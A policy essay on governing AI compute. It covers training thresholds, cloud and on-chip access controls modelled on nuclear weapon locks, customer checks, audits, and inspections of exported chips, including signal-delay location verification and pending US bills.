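One way to improve a model's performance without more training compute is to let it compute for longer when it answers. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when researchers had it generate many answers and repeatedly combine them. If Alibaba trained it on the 36 trillion tokens reported for the Qwen3 family, the training used an estimated total of less than 10^24 FLOP, under a hundredth of the American threshold.

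Training totals leave out the compute used to run a model after training, which can be large. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on a token. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on. For Llama 3 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens.

Tools and surrounding software can also make a model more capable. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone publishes a good design, others can easily copy it. The third source of improvement is restricted material, such as classified data or a government's knowledge of weapons. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training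 compute would have. A developer without the data could not test for that improvement.

Critics of this argument reply that the underlying model still limits what tools and longer computation can achieve. Big Sleep, for example, relied on a model at or near the frontier. This is a good reason to keep training thresholds, since the developers they cover will usually have the most capable systems. But Goemans and colleagues are right that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best models.

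The growth of inference strengthens the case for reporting clusters, because a cluster threshold covers inference as well as training. The 2023 order had such a threshold, but none of the later American laws and bills in the table does. A cluster report would identify the places where someone could train or run models on a large scale. It would not reveal what the chips were doing, and a cloud company would need to know its customers to say who was using them.

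### Capability, spending or company size

Warner's bill avoids compute thresholds by covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks. A board would choose the tests and revise them as models changed. This approach is closest to what the public cares about, and it could cover a small biological model that no compute threshold would catch.

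But a capability trigger cannot provide advance notice of a training run. The developer also has to decide whether its own model is covered, and may have reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities. The phrase "could be modified" makes that decision harder, because a developer cannot foresee every modification, and on a broad reading almost any good model might qualify.

Spending is easier to measure. A company's accounts record what it pays for chips, cloud services and researchers, and outside auditors often already check those accounts. A spending threshold also covers fine-tuning, experiments and the many smaller runs behind a frontier model. But it will miss a cheap but dangerous project, and companies may disagree with regulators about which costs count as AI development. For example, the FRONTIER Act's list of such costs does not clearly include ordinary inference for customers.

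Revenue is the usual measure of company size, but a revenue threshold mainly spares small firms paperwork. It is a poor guide to risk because investors can fund a very large training run before a company sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Goemans and colleagues see value in supervising whole organisations, since a company's incentives and internal checks affect everything it builds. They also warn that compliance can become a formality and that this approach works poorly for open models that many separate groups modify.

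Compute, capability and spending can trigger different duties because they apply at different times. A compute trigger suits a notice before training, since a developer has to plan the chips and data in advance. A capability trigger suits a report before release, when there is a model to test. A spending trigger suits a company's continuing duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting how it uses its models internally.

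The FRONTIER Act combines several triggers, but its higher tiers depend on both revenue and spending. A company that spent $5 billion of its investors' money and earned nothing would therefore not count as "large". If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and used it only internally, it would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework, register or send regular risk summaries. It would also not have to publish a report on the model, because it never released it. Congress could close this gap by removing the revenue condition for any developer that spends more than $1 billion.

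## Access controls in the cloud and on the chip

A developer that trains a model without a licence, or never files a required report, breaks the law, but its chips keep working. Access controls can stop them. An access control is a standing rule or technical device that restricts who may use computing power and for what. A licence, by contrast, is an official's decision on one application. Larch could hold a valid training licence and still be unable to start because its cloud company had suspended its account or because nobody had sent the code its chips needed.

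A lock on a chip or cloud service can stop a user without anyone giving a reason, whereas an official who refuses a licence usually has to give one. The lock's value for accountability therefore depends almost entirely on the rules for whoever controls it.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited more than 15 nuclear weapons sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons it had stationed with its NATO allies. In a letter to President Kennedy, the committee called this custody "fictional" and warned of accidental or unauthorised detonations (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). It also complained that the Defense Department had not given it the legally required information about these arrangements.

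Chet Holifield, the chairman, said more bluntly in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that for all practical purposes the allies had custody of the weapons. He feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized a weapon. During the trip Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay in American hands. The weapons laboratories soon developed one.

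The device became the permissive action link. It prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. In an early version, two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable, and each knew only half of a four-digit code.

According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who thought the locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter troops from using a weapon without orders. They could not fully protect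 a weapon seized by an organised group or foreign power unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

Kennedy's order went further than the committee wanted. Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons entirely in American hands, such as those on navy ships. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried that an explosion could destroy a headquarters and leave American troops with weapons they could not unlock. His worry was reasonable, because the committee had found one base that relied on ordinary telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

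### Who holds the code

Wiesner told Kennedy that "any echelon of command" could hold the code. A distant headquarters could keep it, or the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, which would leave the weapon as ready for use as before. The same lock could therefore concentrate control or leave it with a junior officer.

The locks on America's Minuteman missiles show how little the hardware can matter. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, maintained that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had never enabled or launched a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 technical manual, under which the switches were normally set to 00000000, and a launch checklist with no step for entering any other code. According to an official Air Force history, the service removed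 the enabling code from the launch centres in 1977, partly so that one crew member could sleep on duty. Blair's evidence is much stronger than the Air Force's denial.

A lock gives control to whoever holds the key. The president has sole authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons, so permissive action links, the coded locks on those weapons, protect the president's control against everyone else but don't restrain the president. Congress pressed for the locks but received no code. The Italian government wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, but an American code could only stop Italian troops from using a weapon and gave Italy no power to stop the Americans.

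Locks on nuclear weapons are only partly comparable to locks on AI chips. A nuclear weapon has one lawful user and is idle almost all the time, so a lock that fails shut does no harm in peacetime. Companies use AI chips all day for thousands of purposes, and a mistaken refusal would cost Larch $4.8 million a day in rent. The government also owned the weapons it locked, but it doesn't own most AI chips.

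### What a cloud company can see and refuse

Cloud companies already control access to most rented compute. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving them four roles in regulating frontier AI:

- **Securer.** The company protects its data centres and customers' models, for example against thieves who want a model's weights.
- **Record keeper.** It stores basic information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident to a customer.
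- **Verifier.** It checks customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether a training run stayed below a legal threshold.
- **Enforcer.** It limits or cuts off customers who break the rules, such as a developer without a required licence.

Governments often use private companies in this way. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people.

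According to Heim and colleagues, a cloud company can probably tell from billing records and basic data about hardware use whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's files. The company cannot tell from these records what data the model is learning from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs can be false alarms when training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier gets 5% of each group wrong, it flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Ignoring small jobs would remove most of the false alarms, but nobody has systematically tested these classifiers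 against customers who disguise their work.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated by reviewing its own business records, without opening the customer's content. Many people welcomed the decision, but no law governed how Microsoft investigated or entitled the customer to a hearing.

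The proposal is weakest where a cloud company also develops AI. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover a company's use of its own data centres, so that it cannot escape them by claiming to have no customer. But Google's data-centre staff could hardly act as an independent check on Google DeepMind, so a regulator or outside auditor would have to check it instead.

### Checking who the customer is

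A know-your-customer check establishes who is renting the chips. The details vary between proposals, but a thorough check for a large customer would have six steps:

1. The provider collects the customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment.
2. It compares these with official documents or a company register.
3. It finds out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and who runs the project.
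4. It screens those names against sanctions and export-control lists.
5. It asks what the compute is for and how much the customer expects to use.
6. It compares actual use with that answer, and asks more questions, refuses service or reports the customer if something looks wrong.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to count each customer's chip-hours and trigger a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed needs about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a provider could question the customer at 35 million, halfway to the threshold. But a customer that divided the work equally among ten providers would use only 7 million hours at each. To catch this, providers would have to share information about customers, which raises privacy and competition problems.

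In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners. Providers would also have had to tell BIS when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In practice, they would have had to question American customers too, since a provider cannot know who is foreign without asking.

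BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule. The duty to report training came from President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked. The identity checks were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the government could revive them without Congress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the 2023 order as a working precedent for customer checks, but a rule that never took effect provides little evidence of how well they would work.

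Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to American customers who use frontier-scale compute. This makes sense if the concern is safety, because a dangerous model is no safer when an American company trains it. Extending the checks would also give the government records of its own citizens' research, which calls for stronger limits on who can see those records.

### Two bills on rented chips

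The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access broadly, as a foreign person's access to an item through a network from another location. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the bill would apply only if officials find that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This leaves officials considerable discretion.

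The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins (2026) reported. In June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the House bill and its Senate counterpart. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but criticises the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Senate does not appear to have passed either version, and both will lapse in January if Congress does not act.

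BIS's November 2026 rule has since achieved part of the bill's aim by requiring licences for chips that go to overseas data centres serving certain customers. But a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without anyone exporting them. The bill could cover that company, and it would give BIS clearer legal authority if someone challenged its powers over cloud computing in court.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. Existing law limits what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let them report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Moolenaar said it would also require companies to verify users' identities, but the article's description of the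 bill mentions only voluntary reports.

Voluntary reporting would remove a legal obstacle, but it would do little for accountability. A cloud company could ignore suspicious behaviour by a valuable customer and report it when a less valuable customer did it. The reported customer might never learn of the report or have a chance to correct it.

### Chips that need permission to run

Cloud rules cannot reach a company that uses its own chips and ignores the law. Some researchers therefore propose building the restriction into the chip, which would work only if its owner kept obtaining fresh permission. In general terms, the process would work like this:

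1. The manufacturer builds a public key into the chip. The chip can use it to recognise the digital signature of whoever issues permissions, but cannot produce that signature itself.
2. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the issuer.
3. If the chip's owner meets the rules, the issuer signs a message containing that number and an allowance, such as 30 days of use or a fixed amount of computation.
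4. The chip checks the signature and the number, then runs. The random number stops the owner from using an old permission twice.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another.

The electronics don't have to take up much space. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design that spreads thousands of small security blocks, each with about 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Ten thousand of them would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure and routes all the chip's communications through that processor. It would be easier to protect, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole system.

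Under one licensing scheme, a chip without a valid permission would run at 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, Larch's 88-day training run would take about 24 years.

A chip could also limit its connections to other chips. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. Under one proposal, each chip could communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, and at less than 1 gigabyte a second with anything else. The fastest links between H100s carry up to 900 gigabytes a second. The owner could still run many finished models on small groups of chips but would struggle to combine the groups into a training cluster.

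Better training methods are weakening this idea. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one of these projects exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Llama 3 405B is about 40 times larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can be used to train models at the frontier. But a smaller model trained this way could still be dangerous.

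### How close these controls are to working

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which appeared in April 2026. Ansari surveyed proposals and engineering research from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping ideas and placed each on a four-point scale based on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower rating. These are the ratings that bear on access control:

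| Control | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company suspends or limits a customer | Deployable now | Customers can move abroad or use their own chips |
| Classifying jobs from usage data | Deployable now if customers cooperate | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | Customers can divide work among providers |
| Outside limits on cluster size | Near-term | Training across distant sites is improving |
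| Renewable permission enforced by the chip | Needs research and development | Must resist an attacker who has the chip |
| Built-in limits on links between chips | Speculative | Nobody knows what limit would stop only frontier training |
| Several parties must approve a training run | Speculative | No prototype, and no rule for a party that fails to reply |

The ratings come from a literature review. Ansari did not build the devices or try to break them, so the ratings are more reliable on what exists than on finer distinctions.

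Controls on the chip would also take years to have much effect. One estimate in the paper is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If serious work began at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold by the end of 2025 don't have them. A government worried about the next two years has to rely mainly on cloud companies, licences and inspections.

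### Privacy and security flaws

Usage records can reveal a lot even if nobody reads the customer's data. A rival could infer from a sudden rise in Larch's chip-hours that a new model is coming, and several cloud companies compete with the developers they serve. Heim and colleagues propose keeping only high-level information, much of which providers already collect for billing. A law could also ban providers from using it commercially, set a date for deleting it and require a warrant for anything more detailed. With those limits, the privacy objection is manageable for a few dozen frontier customers. It would be much stronger if governments lowered the threshold to cover ordinary researchers.

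Security flaws are a more serious objection to locks on chips, because the owner may be able to attack the chip in a laboratory, with unlimited time. An attacker could disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a permission, or cut into it and alter its circuits. Researchers repeatedly broke a similar technology, Intel's SGX, which was meant to protect sensitive calculations even from a computer's owner.

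*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that locks can be useful without being unbreakable. They need to make evasion cost companies more than compliance, and to leave evidence inspectors can find if a state tampers with its chips. Even a state would find it impractical to edit thousands of chips one at a time. This argument is persuasive for physical attacks, but less so for the issuer's secret signing key. Anyone who stole the key could authorise smuggled chips, and losing it could eventually stop lawful chips everywhere. The manufacturer could also put the same hidden flaw in every chip it made.

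### Whether buyers would accept the lock

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but it could point to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted telephone calls and let the government decrypt them with keys split between two agencies. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought devices containing the chip, and the government abandoned the plan.

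China, as a buyer, made a similar complaint. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location checks for exported chips. Nvidia denied they existed, and the regulator published no evidence. A year later, Beijing denounced the chip measures in the American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

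China wants companies to buy from Huawei, so it has its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia. But a chip that needs regular permission from Washington would give the United States the power China says it fears. Publishing the design would address the accusation of secrecy, but Chinese buyers would be just as dependent on the United States.

Countries with little compute of their own have a similar worry and less bargaining power. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, reports that the United States and China together account for roughly 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. It warns that whoever hosts the compute can set the rules and "switch off access altogether". In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned refiner in India, after the European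 Union sanctioned it. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Cases like this support a demand from the global South that nobody impose hardware controls without consensus among the countries affected. It is fair for these countries to demand a voice, since voters in India or Kenya cannot remove the officials who would hold the key. But strict consensus would let one government block a safeguard that nearly all the others wanted. A treaty could instead require a large majority to approve the grounds for refusing permission, and bar any state from adding grounds on its own. The United States would have little reason to accept this while its companies dominate the chip market, unless buyers began to choose unlocked chips from elsewhere.

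### Five questions for the key-holder

If the United States required weekly permission from a Commerce Department office to operate each large AI chip, the statute should make that office, rather than the manufacturer or the cloud company, answerable for every refusal. A cloud company that cuts off a customer at an official's request should have to tell the customer who made the request.

Larch would need a court that could act within days, and Congress would need to see the wider pattern of refusals. A foreign customer would be worse off. Nayara could sue Microsoft in India because Microsoft does business there, but an Indian court normally could not order an American government office to renew a permission.

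The forum would also need records it could use. Renewing 20 million chips every week means about 33 decisions a second, so computers would make nearly all of them. A judge or committee could not review each decision, but it could examine the rules the computers apply, every change to those rules, and a permanent log of refusals that shows which official intervened and why.

Consequences should come quickly enough to protect the user. The law could restore permission automatically after three days unless a court agreed to the refusal, and make the government pay for mistakes. Lemnitzer's worry about broken communications also applies here, so chips should keep working through a short failure of the office's computers. However, this protection would also give a dangerous user a few extra days.

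The hardest question is who checks the key-holder. Splitting the signing key between two offices would make it harder to steal, but would not stop a president who could dismiss the heads of both. The Clipper chip had this weakness, because both agencies that held its keys belonged to the executive branch. Congress probably could not hold part of the key, since the Supreme Court has barred it from taking a direct part in carrying out the laws. Congress could instead make the office's power to refuse permission expire each year unless a new law renewed it, as Parliament did with the Mutiny Acts. If Congress did not renew it, chips would keep running, so the office would have to defend its record to keep its power.

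## Audits and inspections to check what is declared

Most controls on compute rely on companies' own declarations. An exporter names its buyer, a developer reports the size of a training run, and a cloud company keeps records of its customers. Any of them can make a mistake or lie. Verification means independently checking whether a declaration about chips or their use is true.

An audit checks records, such as invoices, shipping documents and billing logs. Auditors can work through years of transactions from an office, but the records may be forged. An inspection checks physical things, such as the chips in a data centre. It can confirm that a chip is there on the day of the visit, but inspectors can't see what the chip computed before then.

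### Auditors who answer to the legislature

Parliament's votes on spending would have meant little if nobody had checked how ministers used the money. Britain's Exchequer and Audit Departments Act of 1866 required every government department to produce annual accounts. It also created a Comptroller and Auditor General, who released money only for purposes Parliament had approved and later reported on the accounts to the House of Commons. Ministers could not dismiss this auditor on their own, because removal required a request from both houses. The Public Accounts Committee, which the Commons had set up in 1861, used the reports to question the officials responsible. It still does, normally with a chair from the opposition, and the government has to respond to its recommendations.

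In the United States, auditors inside the Treasury checked most federal accounts until 1921, so the executive branch largely audited itself. That year, the Budget and Accounting Act gave the job to a new General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president appoints its head for a single 15-year term with the Senate's approval, but only Congress can begin an early removal.

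An auditor inside the executive often has better access and can warn managers sooner. But the people being audited, or their superiors, may control the auditor's job. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the auditors inside federal departments, without giving the notice and reasons the law required. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

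A legislature's auditor may lack the power to act on what it finds. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress's auditor, the GAO, could therefore report that officials had licensed a dangerous cluster, but it could not revoke the licence.

Secrecy can also defeat a parliamentary audit. During the 1970s British governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's nuclear missiles, without telling Parliament what it was paying for. Ministers revealed the project in 1980, and the Public Accounts Committee criticised the concealment two years later. A government could hide a compute programme in its defence budget in the same way.

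Compute needs audits at two levels. A regulator has to check the companies, and an auditor who answers to the legislature has to check the regulator. The GAO already does some of the second job. For example, it has counted the licensing staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

### How inspectors count plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A country under full safeguards declares all its nuclear material, and each plant keeps records of what enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with what they can weigh and measure, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. For each part of a plant they calculate:

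Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because nobody can measure every gram stuck in pipes or dissolved in acid, so the agency needs to know how large a gap matters. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the material is fresh, since a country could turn it into bomb parts within weeks.

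Declared amounts of plutonium are hard to check at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had recorded 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than it should have produced. Officials later revised the discrepancy down to 59 kg, still seven significant quantities. There was no evidence that anyone had stolen plutonium.

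### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted full safeguards, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year and found nothing missing. But routine inspections covered only declared places, and Iraq was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets in buildings it had not declared, some of them in the same complex that inspectors were visiting. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found the programme within months. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

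Iraq had also planned to take uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb from it before inspectors could react. The plan did not get far, but it shows why the interval between inspections matters.

In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 countries have since brought into force. These countries must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit other places on a nuclear site and take dust samples, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The agency also began to assess each country as a whole, using satellite images, trade data and other governments' intelligence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that chip inspections should likewise be one part of a system that looks for evasion,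 because an inspectorate that only confirms declarations can repeat the failure in Iraq.

### How many chips would matter

One possible significant quantity for compute is the number of chips that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in most American AI laws and bills. For chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the calculation is:

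10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

The 32,000 chips needed for the run are about 0.16% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A worldwide register could therefore be 99.8% complete and still omit enough chips for the run. The chips would need at least 40 megawatts of electricity. A company would struggle to hide such a site from its power supplier, but a government could do so much more easily.

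The time between inspections also affects how many chips a cheat would need. The run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 96,000 chips for a month or 8,000 for a year. If inspectors came once a year, a cheat could borrow 8,000 chips from declared sites, finish the run and return them before the next visit. With monthly visits, the cheat would have to borrow 96,000, which is much harder to hide.

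The greatest difference between chips and plutonium is that chips are still there after an illegal training run, whereas plutonium used in a secret bomb is missing from the store. The chips need not leave the declared building, so inspectors could account for every one while someone copied the finished model onto a few disks. Chips also emit no radiation that would reveal them and leave no equivalent of uranium dust. A quantity based on chips also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, then two years from now about 3,600 chips could train an equally capable model in 90 days.

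In other ways chips are easier to check. Inspectors can count them exactly, and advanced ones contain a unique cryptographic key that identifies them. Because so few companies make them, an inspectorate could start its count at the factory. Such a count might reveal gaps like the one at Megaspeed, the cloud company in Singapore, where Nvidia reportedly could not account for roughly 50,000 processors. If those processors were as fast as H100s, they would be more than one and a half times the quantity needed for a large run. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) links to a report that a federal indictment now alleges Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

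Usage is much harder to count than chips. An auditor could compare the hours a cluster was available with the hours its customers paid for and the hours it was idle. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is almost a third of the hours available in 90 days, and an auditor ought to notice. But the same run would take only about 3% of the hours at a company with a million chips, which could record them as idle time or maintenance. Electricity meters would help, because working chips draw much more power than idle ones.

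### Ten ways to check exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rated each by how reliably it would detect violations by smugglers, shell companies and well-funded groups with links to a state. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
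| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Dummy servers and false labels |
| Fixed cameras in the data centre | Medium | Fake video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Fake video or a staged room |
| Demanding the return of randomly chosen chips | High | A replica or swapped serial number |
| Measuring signal delay | High | A compromised server |
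| Stronger know-your-customer checks | Medium | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Leaving customers out of the reports |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | A front company with a plausible business |
| Audits of compute supplied to each customer | Medium | Dividing work among providers |

The "high" rating for on-site inspection seems generous. In the indictment over Supermicro servers, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working replicas and relabelled them with real serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check people's credentials and test whether the machines work. Verifying a chip's identity with its cryptographic key would provide stronger evidence than reading a sticker.

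Under a system of random returns, BIS would keep a register of exported chips, draw serial numbers from it at random, and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A smuggler would be unlikely to get a chip back from China in time. The method also needs few requests. If the register lists 2 million chips and 32,000 of them have gone to China, 286 random requests have a 99% chance of including at least one of those 32,000.

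The burden on honest owners would be small. Staff at one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia chips each year because of faults. But embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognise a fake. The sample also cannot include chips that were never on the register, which was also the problem in Iraq.

An audit of compute supplied to customers would cover use as well as location. The cloud company would calculate each customer's total operations, check the figure against its bills, and send the results to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The results would be useful evidence for a prosecution, but reporting twice a year is too slow to prevent misuse. A customer could start a 90-day run on 1 January and finish it three months before the June report.

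BIS could not do most of this work itself. The administration requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave it short of resources. They suggest that exporters or accredited private auditors do much of it. No accreditation system exists yet, and any new one would need to address the conflict of interest in ordinary company audits, where the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. BIS could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor for each site and charging the exporter.

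### Finding a chip by signal delay

A signal needs time to travel, so a quick reply proves that a chip is near. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

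Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it has 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the sender. It is probably much nearer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

An owner can slow the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer is harder. Signals travel about 50% faster through air than through ordinary fibre, so a cautious inspector would use a limit of 1,500 km. A system that estimates location from typical internet delays is easier to fool, because a private high-speed cable can make a distant chip reply unusually quickly. Someone who extracted the chip's key or took control of the landmark could defeat either method.

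The check's usefulness depends on how far the server is from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is good evidence that the chip is not in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, and a server there would need a reply in about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify most countries but not a particular building.

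The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. But it cannot find a chip in a crate or warehouse, and it does not show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass every check.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses signal delay and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, probably around 1% of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia gave no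 start date for the requirement. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before a Senate committee, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

The requirement is welcome, but it leaves Nvidia in charge of checking its own customers. Nvidia loses revenue if it finds a large buyer in violation, and no law stops it from relaxing the requirement once Congress loses interest.

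### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June he proposed adding another version of the act to the House defence bill.

Under the June text, exported AI chips for data centres need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The options include:

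- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that officials consider reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks by signal delay through a trusted server.

These options differ greatly in strength. A statement from Microsoft about its own data centre in Malaysia is a declaration that someone else would still have to verify. The text requires officials to find that the company actually controls the chips, but does not require anyone to count them.

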